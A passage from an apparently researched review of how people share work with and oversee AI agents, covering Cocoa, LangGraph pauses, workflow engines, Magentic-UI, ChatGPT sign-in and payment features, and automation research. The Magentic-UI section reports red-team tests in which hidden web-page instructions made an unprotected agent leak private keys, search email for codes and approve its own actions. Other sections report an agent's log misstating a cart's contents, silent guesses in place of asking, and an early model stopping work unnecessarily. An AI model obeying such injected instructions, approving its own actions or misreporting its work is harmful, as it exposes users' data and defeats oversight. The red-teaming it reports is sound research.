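The lab study is therefore better evidence for editing an agent's results than for claiming whole steps. Both count as step takeover, but Feng and colleagues' argument about deciding in advance depends on claiming whole steps.

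The comparison also can't show which features made Cocoa easier to steer. The chatbot didn't show an editable plan, so the improvement could have come from the plan, from running one step at a time, from editing results directly or from some combination. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing versions of Cocoa with individual features removed. Participants also watched a video about Cocoa and practised with it for about ten minutes, but received no training on the chatbot because chatbots were already familiar. The paper's first author ran every session, which may have led participants to rate Cocoa more favourably.

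### A week with Cocoa

Seven of the 16 participants then used Cocoa for a week on research projects of their choice. Feng and colleagues asked them to spend at least 90 minutes with it in total, checked the system's logs for regular activity and interviewed each person at the end.

The participants kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab, including making strategic decisions, developing arguments, reading papers closely and running experiments. One participant often claimed the final step of a plan because it concerned the project's main innovation, and they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before. Another had the agent find literature, claimed a step to add notes from interviews they had conducted, and then had the agent propose ideas based on both.

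A user step can be any kind of work, including work away from the computer, as long as the user can bring back a result. Cocoa's agent couldn't execute code or interview anyone, for example, but a user could do either as a step. This is an advantage over environment takeover, because taking over the agent's browser gives the user only what is in the browser.

Which steps people kept for themselves also depended on how far along they were. The participant with the interview notes said they would have given the agent more steps if they had only been exploring a new topic. A fixed division of labour would have suited them at one stage of the project and annoyed them at another.

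The evidence for this change is weaker than the lab evidence. Feng and colleagues don't report how many steps each person kept, so the size of the change is unknown. All seven were volunteers who had already tried Cocoa, and they had no other system to compare it with during the week. They were also computer scientists doing literature research, which divides easily into searches and lists.

GPT-4o is also several generations old now. Users kept the innovation step partly because they expected the agent to fail at it. With a stronger agent, they might not need to claim steps for that reason, but they would still have reason to claim the ones they learn from or enjoy.

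### Pausing and resuming in LangGraph

Cocoa is a research system, but developers who want to include a person in their own agent's work can use LangGraph, a framework from LangChain. A LangGraph program consists of nodes, which are pieces of code such as "find trains" or "pay", and connections that determine which node runs next. If the developer writes one node for each step of a plan, the program can stop between steps or in the middle of one.

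A pause works as follows:

1. The developer puts an interrupt command in a node, at the point where the program needs a person.
2. When the program reaches the command, LangGraph stops it. A component known as the checkpointer writes the program's state, including the results so far, to storage. In a finished product this would normally be a database.
3. LangGraph passes a question or a draft to the application, which shows it to the person. It can wait indefinitely for an answer.
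4. The application sends back the answer with the task's thread ID, which tells LangGraph which saved state to load. An application that used a new ID by mistake would start an empty task.
5. LangGraph runs the interrupted node again from its first line. This time, when it reaches the interrupt command, it uses the person's answer instead of pausing.

The last stage can surprise developers, because LangGraph keeps the work of earlier nodes but repeats whatever the current node did before the pause. Suppose one node reserves a seat, asks the user to approve the price and then pays. When the user approves, the node starts over and may reserve a second seat.

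LangChain advises developers to place such actions after the interrupt or move them to a separate node. Otherwise, the action should be idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, as with "set the seat to 14A" but not "add a seat". Even if the payment comes after the approval, a node that pays and then crashes before finishing could pay again when LangGraph retries it.

The saved state also records the task as it was before the pause, so it may be out of date when the task resumes. If the user takes until the next morning to approve a £48 train fare, the fare could have risen to £90. LangChain recommends rechecking prices, stock and rules after a long wait, before taking any action that changes something.

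If the person only answers yes or no, the pause is a confirmation. A developer can also show the person part of the saved state and let them edit it before the next node runs. In the train booking, the user could remove two trains from the agent's list and add one it had missed. That edit would be a step takeover, like Nora's correction of the list of papers.

LangChain also offers a ready-made component that pauses an agent when it tries to use a particular tool, such as one for sending email. According to LangChain, the person can respond in up to four ways, depending on which ones the developer allows. At step 10 of the train booking they would work like this:

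- **Approve:** the agent sends the email as written.
- **Edit:** the user changes the recipient or the text, and the agent sends the new version.
- **Reject:** the agent doesn't send the email and receives the user's reason.
- **Respond:** the user supplies the tool's result in place of the tool.

Approving and rejecting are confirmations. Editing goes a little further because the user rewrites the action, though the agent still carries it out. With "respond", the user does the tool's work, which makes it a small takeover of a single step. LangChain intends "respond" mainly for tools the agent uses to ask the user a question, such as "Which of these trains do you want?"

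The choice between rejecting and responding matters because the model treats a response as a successful result from the tool. If the user objects to the email by responding "no, I'll call her instead", the agent may carry on as though it had sent the message. LangChain also warns that large edits may lead the model to reconsider its approach, use the tool several times or do something unexpected.

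A developer can also write a rule that makes the agent pause only for some actions. LangChain's component checks the rule again when the person answers, and if the rule no longer applies, the tool runs regardless of the answer. For example, a rule might require approval for payments made before 9 am. If the agent pauses at 8:55 and the user rejects the payment at 9:05, the payment still goes through. LangChain tells developers to write rules that always give the same result for the same action.

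### Workflow engines that wait for a person

Businesses used software to divide work into steps long before they had AI agents. A workflow engine runs a process such as a loan application by calling one program after another and recording each result, though some steps have always needed people.

In Amazon's workflow engine, Step Functions, a step can send a request with a token attached and then wait for the token to come back. AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* describes a credit check in which an outside system does the work and returns the result with the token, and the process then continues. The step can wait for up to a year, or the developer can set a shorter limit, such as ten minutes, after which the step fails.

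Step Functions can accept a result from either a program or a person. A developer could show the application to a member of staff, who would take over the full step by doing the credit check and entering the outcome. The person has a smaller role in AWS's own example, *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions*, where the workflow emails someone for confirmation and proceeds once they approve.

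Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents, distinguishes between confirming an action and handing it over. With "user confirmation", the agent pauses before an action and the application asks the user to approve or reject it. With "return of control", the agent passes the whole action to the application. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, the application can then show the action to the user, change its details or reject it. A developer could use this to let the user do the work, but would have to build the screen for it.

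Camunda, another workflow engine, has step takeover built in. Camunda's *User tasks* explains that when a process reaches a user task, it stops until a person completes the work. The task usually includes a form with instructions, and it can have a due date and a list of people allowed to claim it. By default, everything the person enters becomes part of the process's data, so later steps can use it as they would a program's output.

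In all these systems, the developer or process designer decides in advance where people will take part. An employee can choose the train only if the designer made that choice a user task. In Cocoa, the person who gave the agent the job can claim that step and change their mind after seeing the first results. Fixed assignments suit a company that wants the same manager to check every refund, but they give an individual user little freedom.

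Jira, Atlassian's project-tracking software, lies somewhere in between. Its units of work are larger, such as fixing a bug, and a team can assign them to people or to agents. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* recommends dividing the work according to how serious a mistake would be. Agents can be responsible for well-specified tasks, while people are responsible for certain decisions from the start. For work that agents prepare, Jira can require a named person to approve it before it moves to the next stage. Assigning a task to a person works like a user step in Cocoa, and the approval is a confirmation.

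### Research agents with editable plans

The products closest to Cocoa in purpose are research agents, which search for sources and write a report. Many now show the user a plan. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can review and change the plan before the research begins. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes a similar process, in which the user can select "Edit plan" before "Start research". Developers who use Google's research agent in their own software can discuss the plan with it over several messages before approving it, according to *Gemini Deep Research agent*.

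Feng and colleagues wrote that deep research systems left no room for users to take part once the research had started. ChatGPT users can now interrupt at any time to change the focus or the sources. This gives them control over the plan, but neither company describes a way to assign a step to the user. Someone who wants to choose the key papers personally can add their own files at the beginning, but after that they can only tell the agent what to do differently.

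Elicit, a commercial research tool, comes much closer. It helps with systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and select them by fixed criteria. The software collects papers, screens them, extracts data and writes a report. The user can add papers, edit the screening criteria, and open any paper to read the passage behind Elicit's decision and reverse the decision. For large organizations, Elicit offers a version in which two people make screening decisions independently and then settle their disagreements. This is a thorough form of step takeover, because they see Elicit's recommendations but make the decisions themselves.

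Elicit is also more flexible than Cocoa about the order of steps. When it introduced the feature, Elicit said users could return to any step and change it, or run one step without the others. This is probably easier for Elicit to allow because every review has the same few stages, so its designers could work out in advance what each stage needs, whereas Cocoa's agent writes a new plan for every question.

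| System | What the user can do | Form of control |
|---|---|---|
| Cocoa | Claim any step or edit its output | Step takeover |
| LangGraph | Answer a question or edit saved results where the developer has added a pause | Either, depending on the developer |
| LangChain's tool review | Approve, edit, reject or respond | Mostly confirmation; "respond" is a step takeover |
| Step Functions | Return a decision or a finished result | Either; Amazon's tutorial shows confirmation |
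| Camunda user task | Do the work and enter the result | Step takeover, where the designer has placed it |
| Jira | Own a task, or approve an agent's work | Step takeover for the first, confirmation for the second |
| ChatGPT and Gemini deep research | Edit the plan before the start; in ChatGPT, also redirect the research | Neither |
| Elicit | Add papers and reverse screening decisions | Step takeover |

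### What a step's name can hide

In all of these designs, the user judges a step by its description or its result, which may not show what the agent did. For example, an agent carrying out the harmless-sounding step "Choose a seat" could accept a £12 insurance offer on the same page. A user who had claimed only step 5 wouldn't see it happen. If they had also claimed the payment, they would at least see the higher total.

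Cocoa's users ran into a mild version of this problem. Three of the seven people in the week-long study wanted to know more about the information each step used. Another couldn't tell whether the agent was using their other plans when it wrote a new one. The agent was using them, but nothing on the screen showed this.

Editing a step's output helps with mistakes the user can see. Users can easily delete an irrelevant paper from a list, but it is much harder for them to notice that the agent missed an important one unless they already know the field. Nora could correct the agent's list because she remembered what her collaborator had recommended.

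Designers can reduce the problem by dividing a task into smaller steps. "Choose a seat" could become "open the seat map", "select a window seat" and "decline all extras". But the user then has to read three descriptions instead of one. As the steps get smaller, the plan becomes more like a list of clicks, and at some point watching the browser would be simpler.

Some tasks also can't be sensibly planned in advance. Someone who asks an agent to find out why a website keeps crashing can't know whether step 4 will involve the database or an expired certificate. Any initial plan would be mostly guesswork, so a person who claimed one of its later steps would have little idea what that step would involve.

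Feng and colleagues give two answers to this: replanning, which lets later steps change as results come in, and matching the length of the plan to the task. A literature review is predictable enough for a full plan, but a few participants preferred to plan one step at a time when brainstorming, because they couldn't tell what they would want next until they had seen the last result. Feng and colleagues recommend shorter, partial plans for that kind of work.

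Partial plans make step takeover possible in open-ended tasks, but the user can reserve only the steps planned so far. If the plan covers only the next two steps, the user has to return regularly to see what the agent proposes next, which uses up some of the attention that planning ahead was supposed to save.

Camunda's *AI agents* describes another way to handle unpredictable work, in which the designer gives the agent a set of permitted steps without fixing their order. The agent can repeat steps, skip them or run several at once. Johnson (2025) explains on the company's blog that these steps can include tasks for people, so an agent can call on a person the same way it calls on a database.

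The agent still decides whether and when to use such a task. For decisions that must reach a person, the designer can put the human task outside the agent's control. In one of Camunda's examples, an agent checks whether a shipment meets export rules. A fixed rule then sends every flagged shipment to a human reviewer, however the agent reached its answer. The website investigation could work the same way. The user wouldn't know what the agent would try, but they could require that any change to the live site come to them.

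## The case for combining both forms and asking the person for less

A system that offers both forms of takeover can handle parts of the train booking that either form alone would miss. A user who wants to choose the train can claim step 5 in advance, which reserves the step for them even if they are away when the agent reaches it. A live browser alone doesn't do this, but it lets the user deal with a CAPTCHA that wasn't in the plan and so couldn't be claimed.

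Designers who take this view also try to limit what the agent asks for. An agent that needs a password doesn't need the user to run the whole browser. It should request the smallest contribution that lets it continue, and that varies with the obstacle:

| What stops the agent | Smallest contribution that is enough | Form |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know whether the user has a railcard | A one-line answer | Single input |
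| Two trains fit the request equally well | Picking one from a list | Step takeover |
| The website wants a password | Typing it into a form | Single input |
| A CAPTCHA covers the page | Solving it in the browser | Environment takeover |
| The next click will spend £48 | A yes or no | Confirmation |

### How Magentic-UI shares out a task

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype, is a team of AI agents led by one called the Orchestrator. WebSurfer operates a browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer reads and converts files. Mozannar and colleagues also made the user a member of the team, under the name UserProxy, so the Orchestrator can assign steps to the user just as it does to WebSurfer.

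If a request is unclear, the Orchestrator first asks the user a question. It then writes a plan that gives each step a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. To make a spreadsheet of recent papers, for example, WebSurfer finds the papers and Coder creates the file. The user can edit, add, delete and reorder steps, or ask for changes in a message. The agents start work only after the user accepts the plan.

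Mozannar and colleagues expect this early effort to save work later, since a misunderstanding is much easier to correct before an agent has worked on it for an hour. The user may also have information the agent lacks. In their example, an agent looking for a Surface laptop charger might reasonably plan to search Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's website sells the official one can change that step.

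Once the work is under way, the Orchestrator repeats three checks:

1. Does the plan need to change? If so, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.
2. Is the current step complete? If so, it moves on to the next step.
3. Which agent should act now, and with what instruction?

The user can pause the team at any time. They can also take control immediately by clicking on the live view of the browser. A notice then appears, with confirmation that they are in control and a request to tell the agent about anything they change.

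The plan and the live browser make up for each other's weaknesses. Mozannar and colleagues often found that an agent did more during a step than the step's description implied. An agent can also run into an error and try another route without going back to the Orchestrator. The plan doesn't show the extra actions or the change of route, but a user watching the browser might see them.

Magentic-UI is weaker than Cocoa at letting the user reserve work. Mozannar and colleagues don't describe a switch for claiming a step, although a user could probably get the same result by rewriting step 5 as "ask me which train I want". On three of the four benchmarks the team used, the median plan also had only two steps, so claiming one would often mean doing half the plan.

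When the Orchestrator decides who should work next, it reads a description of UserProxy that includes the instruction to try the other agents before asking the user. According to this description, the user can see WebSurfer's browser and help with CAPTCHAs, but can't write or run code.

Mozannar and colleagues chose the rule's wording through informal testing. They had no data on the right moments to interrupt someone, so they couldn't tune the rule against it. The rule probably makes some tasks take longer. When they ran Magentic-UI without a user on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 live websites, the median time was 114 seconds for successful runs and 237 seconds for failed ones. They suspect the agent spent the extra time trying different approaches. If the user could have answered a question in five seconds, asking would have been better than spending two minutes on failed attempts.

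### The action guard

An agent can buy the wrong ticket without getting stuck, so asking for help only after failures doesn't protect the user's money. For such cases, Magentic-UI has a separate action guard that checks every action before the agent carries it out.

The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The user has to approve or reject actions labeled "always", while actions labeled "never" go ahead without approval. If the label is "maybe", a language model reads the proposed action and the task history, then decides whether the user needs to approve the action.

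Mozannar and colleagues give uploading a file, clicking a button and scrolling a page as examples of the three labels. In the train booking, they would work like this:

- **Scrolling through the trains at step 3:** never irreversible. WebSurfer scrolls without asking anyone.
- **Uploading a photo of a student card at step 7, to prove that the user qualifies for a discount:** always irreversible. The user has to approve it.
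- **Clicking "Pay" at step 9:** maybe irreversible. The judge's instructions list purchases among the actions that need approval, so it should send this one to the user.

The agent will therefore always ask the user about the photo, but it will ask about the payment only if a model judges that it should. This is because actions are labelled by type, and "click" covers both "Pay" and "Show later trains". Marking every click as irreversible would make the agent too tedious to use.

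The judge's instructions are to consider safety, privacy, data and the effect on other people, and to require approval in uncertain cases. But none of the team's four evaluations measured how often the judge was wrong. Users who don't want to depend on it can set Magentic-UI to ask before every action.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system's defences as a whole using 24 attacks they designed themselves, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. None of the attacks worked against the default settings.

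The guard was part of the reason, but the sandbox also protected users from their own bad approvals. In one scenario, the agent asked for permission to read a private key, a file that can give access to other computers. Even if the user said yes, the agent couldn't read the key because it was outside the sandbox.

The team then switched off the protections in an experimental version running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions on web pages got the agent to leak private keys and search email for one-time codes. They also got it to log in to Magentic-UI's own interface and approve its own actions, and a confirmation step gives no protection if the agent can do that.

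### A simulated user on GAIA

Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA to find out whether a little help improves results. GAIA is a benchmark whose questions can require web browsing, reading files and writing code. People score 92% on it.

The agents used GPT-4o, and another language model played the user. This simulated user could comment on the plan, respond when Magentic-UI asked for help, and supply an answer if Magentic-UI didn't produce one. In one version, it ran on o4-mini, a stronger model than GPT-4o. In the other, it ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written method for solving each question.

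| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks with a request for help | Average requests in those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – | – |
| Stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Same model with a written method | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light feedback can improve an agent's results at a fraction of the cost of having people do the tasks. The improvement is large, but requests for help explain less than half of it in either version. With the written method, accuracy rose by almost 22 percentage points, and requests would account for only 10 of those even if every one had turned a failure into a success. The rest probably came from comments on the plan and from the 18% of tasks in which the simulated user supplied the final answer. A real person in that role would have to review every plan and finish almost one task in five, which is more work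 than answering an occasional question.

The experiment also didn't test environment takeover, because the simulated user had no tools and couldn't operate the browser. The results therefore support shared planning and asking for help, but they can't show what the live browser adds.

The written methods also gave the simulated user an unrealistic advantage, since few people have a worked solution to a task they are delegating. Some of the methods contained the answer, so the researchers adjusted the simulated user's instructions to stop it from giving answers away. It still did so in 6% of the tasks in which Magentic-UI gave a final answer. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound on the value of human help, because real users can step in whenever they like. But unlike the simulated user, real users are sometimes slow, distracted or asleep.

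These results are for 2025 models, and by July of that year the leading system on GAIA's test questions scored 80% with no user. Better agents can achieve much of the improvement that the simulated user provided, at least on questions with one correct answer, but they can't work out by themselves which of two equally good trains someone would prefer.

### Twelve people with three tasks each

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. All knew something about agents, but none had used Magentic-UI before. They ran three tasks at the same time: order a Hawaiian pizza, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

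Participants gave the system an average usability score of 74.58 out of 100. Nine of the 12 agreed that it was easy to use, but only five wanted to use it frequently.

Participants used the two kinds of control for different purposes, which fits the argument that people need both forms. Most edited the plan before the work began, usually to add a preference. They stepped in during the work when the agent was slow or wrong, for example when it chose Monday's prices after one participant had asked for a weekend. Some stepped in to make a decision themselves, and one was curious about something on the page.

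Each form of takeover also failed for some people. Three found that Magentic-UI ignored their changes to the plan. Two took over the browser to solve CAPTCHAs but still couldn't get past them.

The study only partly supports asking people for less. Six participants thought that adding something to a shopping cart shouldn't need approval. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves. But five wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was unclear, for example about their budget for a restaurant. Four wanted to be able to suggest an alternative when the action guard offered only yes or no. Participants seemed to dislike pointless requests rather than want as few requests as possible, so a designer who counted only interruptions would miss what bothered them.

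The study had no comparison group of people who did the tasks alone, with only a plan, or with only a live browser, so it can't show that the combination works better than either form. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure productivity and that doing so would require long controlled trials.

A later paper, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), reports results from what appears to be the same study, with the same tasks and some of the same quotations. Participants had an editable plan, a live browser and an action guard. Among the attempts that finished, the person and the agent together still got the pizza task wrong in one of nine, the recipe task in five of ten, and the savings in the aquarium task in ten of 12.

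### From Magentic-UI to MagenticLite

Microsoft replaced Magentic-UI with a new version, MagenticLite, in May 2026. It uses small models that can run on a user's own hardware. Magentic-UI is still available separately, according to Microsoft's *MagenticLite*.

The new version changes the balance between the two forms. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* lists three features that were kept: a view of the agent's reasoning and actions, direct control for the user, and approval at critical points. The list doesn't include the editable plan. MagenticLite plans one step at a time, which the team says makes it easier to correct course during long tasks. The user also has less to inspect or take over at the start.

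The team also changed when the agent stops to ask. Fara, the model that operates the browser, learned in training to recognize critical points such as logins, payments and irreversible submissions. Its first version sometimes stopped unnecessarily, which was also the complaint about the shopping cart. The team changed the training for the next version, Fara1.5, so that these stops no longer block useful work such as filling in forms.

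In Magentic-UI, a separate model judged WebSurfer's doubtful clicks. MagenticLite moves some of that responsibility to the model doing the clicking, Fara, which also detects critical points in the browser. If Fara misinterprets a page and treats "Confirm" as only saving a draft, the same error could stop it from asking the person. Microsoft Research doesn't report how often Fara1.5 misses a critical point or stops unnecessarily.

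### The secure sign-in form in ChatGPT Work

MagenticLite still uses environment takeover for logins. In a demonstration by Behl, Shi and Mozannar (*MagenticLite*), the agent needs to email a document, so the user takes control of the browser and signs in. The agent then writes the message.

OpenAI used to handle logins the same way in Operator and ChatGPT agent. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work initially couldn't sign in to websites at all, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. On August 25, 2026, OpenAI gave it a secure sign-in form. At step 6 of the train booking, the form would work like this:

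1. The agent reaches the rail company's sign-in page and pauses.
2. A second AI model checks the request, and the place where the user's details will go, for signs of phishing. A phishing page imitates a real one in order to steal passwords.
3. The user sees the website's address and a preview of the form. They can also inspect the live page.
4. The user enters a username and password, along with a security code if the website requires one.
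5. The username and password bypass the model and go to the remote browser. OpenAI says ChatGPT doesn't store them.
6. The agent continues with step 7 in the signed-in browser.

A step that used to require taking over the environment now requires only one input from the user, who fills in a short form instead of operating a remote browser on a phone screen. Notebookcheck reports that the form works with password managers, which removes one inconvenience of signing in on a remote computer.

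The phishing check matters because the agent chose the page and may have followed a bad search result. A user who receives a sign-in request on their phone doesn't know how the agent got there, whereas they would have some idea if they had gone to the rail company's website themselves. The check and the preview give the user two chances to notice a fake page. OpenAI doesn't say how many fake pages the second model catches, and it warns that its safeguards don't eliminate every risk.

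The agent can still use the account afterward, as it can after a takeover. The cloud browser holds a cookie, a small file that proves to the website that the user has signed in. As Notebookcheck points out, this cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or security code. It stays in the browser after the booking is finished.

In a later task, the agent could therefore open the rail account again and see past journeys, a home address or other saved details. OpenAI has ChatGPT ask for confirmation before it makes a payment or takes another action that is hard to reverse. Reading travel history is neither, so ChatGPT might not ask the user again.

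Keeping the password from the model is still useful. A model that has never seen it can't type it into the wrong website or include it in a message, and it can't sign in again once the session is over.

An early test suggests that the form can't replace takeover. On an iPhone, the MacStories reviewer signed in to one website with only the form but had to take over on another for Apple's CAPTCHA. In Safari on a Mac, neither the form nor a manual takeover worked.

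OpenAI has since reduced the user's part in payment to a small request as well. In November 2026 it introduced ChatGPT Wallet for dots, agents in ChatGPT that can shop for the user. According to its release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent pays with a substitute for the card number and never sees the real one. For now, OpenAI offers the wallet only to adult Pro subscribers in the United States, and some websites may refuse purchases made by agents.

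With both features, the user would fill in a form at step 6 of a booking and give a fingerprint at step 9. Operator's users had to take over the browser at both steps.

### What a small request can miss

A small request helps only if the agent detects that it needs something from the person. In six of the 12 attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent had good reason to ask for help, but it never got stuck because the estimate let it carry on. The instruction to try everything else first may even encourage this kind of guess.

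It also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, according to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

The GAIA results support the same conclusion. With the best-informed simulated user, Magentic-UI got 48% of the questions wrong. It asked for help in 10% of tasks and left the final answer to the user in 18%. Even if it failed in all of those, it gave its own wrong answer without asking for help in about a fifth of all tasks.

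Small requests also show the user less of what the agent has been doing. Suppose the agent chose Saturday by mistake at step 2. A user who takes over the browser at step 6 may see the wrong date next to the password box. A user who gets only a sign-in form sees the rail company's address and a preview of the login, both correct. At step 9, that user approves one ticket from Leeds to London for £48. If the description of the ticket leaves out the date, they buy a ticket for the wrong day even though they answered every request correctly.

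Designers can reduce this risk by showing the important facts with each request. Before a payment, these would be the date, the departure time, the seat and the price. If the agent writes the summary, the summary can repeat the agent's mistake. In the one pizza order that went wrong, Magentic-UI's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. A screenshot of the cart would have shown the two items.

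Offering several kinds of control also gives people more to learn. Three of the 12 participants said it was hard to know how to use Magentic-UI's features to help the agent. A change made in either the browser or the plan may also not reach the other, which is why the browser notice includes a request for users to report what they did. If someone switches from the 18:03 to the 18:33 on the rail website and doesn't report it, the plan will still list the 18:03. The agent could then change the booking back if it later rewrites the plan.

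## Which form lets people see and stop mistakes

Designers who favour environment takeover want the user to watch what the agent has done, while those who favour step takeover want the user to read what it plans to do. Each approach hides some mistakes that the other would show.

Suppose the agent types "London" at step 2 of the train booking and the website's search box completes it as "London Road (Brighton)". The plan still shows a tick beside "Enter the stations and the date", so a person would have to look at the screen to see that the ticket is for the wrong city.

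Suppose step 10 of the plan is "Email the departure time to the friend", but the friend needs the arrival time. Steps 1 to 9 go correctly, so someone watching the browser can see the mistake only when the agent writes the email, perhaps a second before sending it. A user who read the plan at the start could have changed "departure" to "arrival" then.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected real agent mistakes in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*. One Reddit user asked an agent for flights on the 19th and 26th, and it selected the 18th and 27th, a mistake visible on the screen. In another case, an agent took the word "spreadsheet" to mean a questionnaire and produced a survey nobody had asked for. A plan with the step "create a questionnaire" would have exposed the misunderstanding before the work began.

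An agent's running commentary can correctly describe the click it intends while the actual click lands somewhere else, so reading the commentary isn't enough to catch mistakes. Another Reddit user found that when the agent said it would click at (637, 20), it clicked at (1274, 40). Both numbers are exactly doubled, so the cause was probably a difference in scale between the agent's screenshot and the real screen.

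### Why people who watch automation miss things

Engineers met this problem in aircraft, power plants and refineries long before AI agents existed. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes people as "out of the loop" when a computer controls a process and they only supervise it. They may miss changes, trust the computer too much, lose track of the system's state and forget how to do the work by hand.

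In one example, a Boeing 747's autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. The pilot didn't know about the engine until the autopilot failed too, and the plane fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. In 1987, a crew in Detroit relied on an automatic warning to tell them if they had set the wings incorrectly for take-off. The warning didn't work, nobody checked by hand, and all but one of the people on board died.

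An agent can hide trouble much as that autopilot did, as when Magentic-UI estimated the aquarium's youth price and carried on.

Answering yes or no doesn't put the user back in the loop. Kaber and Endsley count people who accept or reject a computer's actions as out of the loop, because they still have to work out what the computer has been doing. Confirming actions therefore shares a weakness with watching the agent. A user who takes over step 5 of the train booking is fully involved in choosing the train, but is out of the loop again by step 6.

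Kaber and Endsley had 30 university students play a simple game to find out how much work a computer should take over. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen, and the students had to eliminate them before they arrived. The researchers compared ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In some sessions the automation failed three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute. In others, the researchers froze the game at random moments and asked the student what was going on.

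While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse when they and the computer worked out strategies together. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that, on the same kind of task, having the computer carry out the actions helped in normal running but hurt people's ability to recover when the automation failed.

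That arrangement resembles a user choosing a train and letting the agent book it on a website. It works well until the agent makes a mistake on the site. The user then has to take over partway through, without having operated the website or followed the booking so far.

Only part of this evidence applies to agents. The boxes kept moving during a failure, whereas a page on a rail website usually stays the same while the user reads it. A slow reaction therefore usually does little harm, except in cases such as a seat reservation that expires after a few minutes. People are also unlikely to forget how to book a train.

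Research on automated driving deals with a more urgent version of the problem, since a driver may have only seconds to understand the road and take the wheel. Some cars require the driver to supervise constantly, which is similar to watch mode. More automated cars let the driver do something else as long as they can take over when the car alerts them, which is closer to an agent that asks for help. Unlike a car on a motorway, though, an agent can usually stop safely where it is.

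But waiting helps only after someone has noticed a problem. If nobody notices "London Road (Brighton)", the agent will buy the ticket without waiting. The older findings about failing to notice problems therefore apply more directly to agents than those about slow reactions.

### An experiment with flawed plans

If people are bad at monitoring an agent as it works, letting them inspect its plan first might help. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each person did the same six everyday tasks with an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent first wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action. The tasks were simulated, so no one's money was at risk, although participants earned a small bonus for good plans and correct results.

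The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan before the agent started. Another could check each action before the agent carried it out, then approve it, comment on it or replace it with their own. A third group could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Participants replaced actions, which is a small takeover of a single step, 445 times and commented 254 times.

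Three of the six plans were correct from the start, and the other three contained flaws. The table shows the share of correct results in each group.

| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
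| Set and change alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan helped with the currency task. The plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it missed one of them. Participants could fix this by splitting the step in two, but few did, even though the tutorial explained the one-action limit.

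On the alarm task, the agent's plan was already correct, and people who could edit it got significantly worse results than people who couldn't. Across all six tasks, letting people edit lowered the average quality of the plans.

Checking the agent's actions made the clearest difference in the Japan trip task. The plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and participants could correct this if they compared the two. Even when a person reviewed every action, more than three-quarters of attempts at this task failed.

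The experiment also gives a rough measure of how often tasks fail in ways that someone reading only the plan would not see. Participants and the agent carried out 717 plans with the top quality rating, and 235 of them ended in the wrong result. In almost half of those failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but filled in a wrong detail, as when an agent clicks the wrong day in the right calendar. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some point.

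He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan and each result, to measure calibrated trust, which means trusting what is right and distrusting what is wrong. Neither editing plans nor checking actions improved calibrated trust overall, and involvement made people less confident.

Among participants who could read the flawed plans but not edit them, 79% to 97% trusted each one, depending on the task and the group. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and left no room for improvement. He et al. suggest that the clear, logical layout made the plans seem reliable.

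Some of that trust was more reasonable than the scoring implies. The flawed plan for the credit card bill still produced the right result 78% of the time without human involvement, so participants who expected it to work were usually correct. The currency plan is a better test because it never worked unless someone edited it, and at least 80% of the people who couldn't edit it still trusted it.

These results count against relying on an editable plan as the main safeguard. They don't show that watching the environment would be better, because participants saw each action as a card in a chat, not on a live website. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model. Newer agents write better plans, so users will see fewer flawed ones, but a rare flaw in a well-written plan may be no easier to spot.

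People also could not change the plan once the agent started work, which supports combining the two views. A participant who noticed during the currency task that one exchange was missing could not add it. He et al. recommend letting people correct the plan and the actions at the same time, and showing the expected action beside each step of the plan. In the train booking, "Enter the stations and the date" would appear next to "Leeds, London Road (Brighton), Friday".

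### When people watch and when they step in

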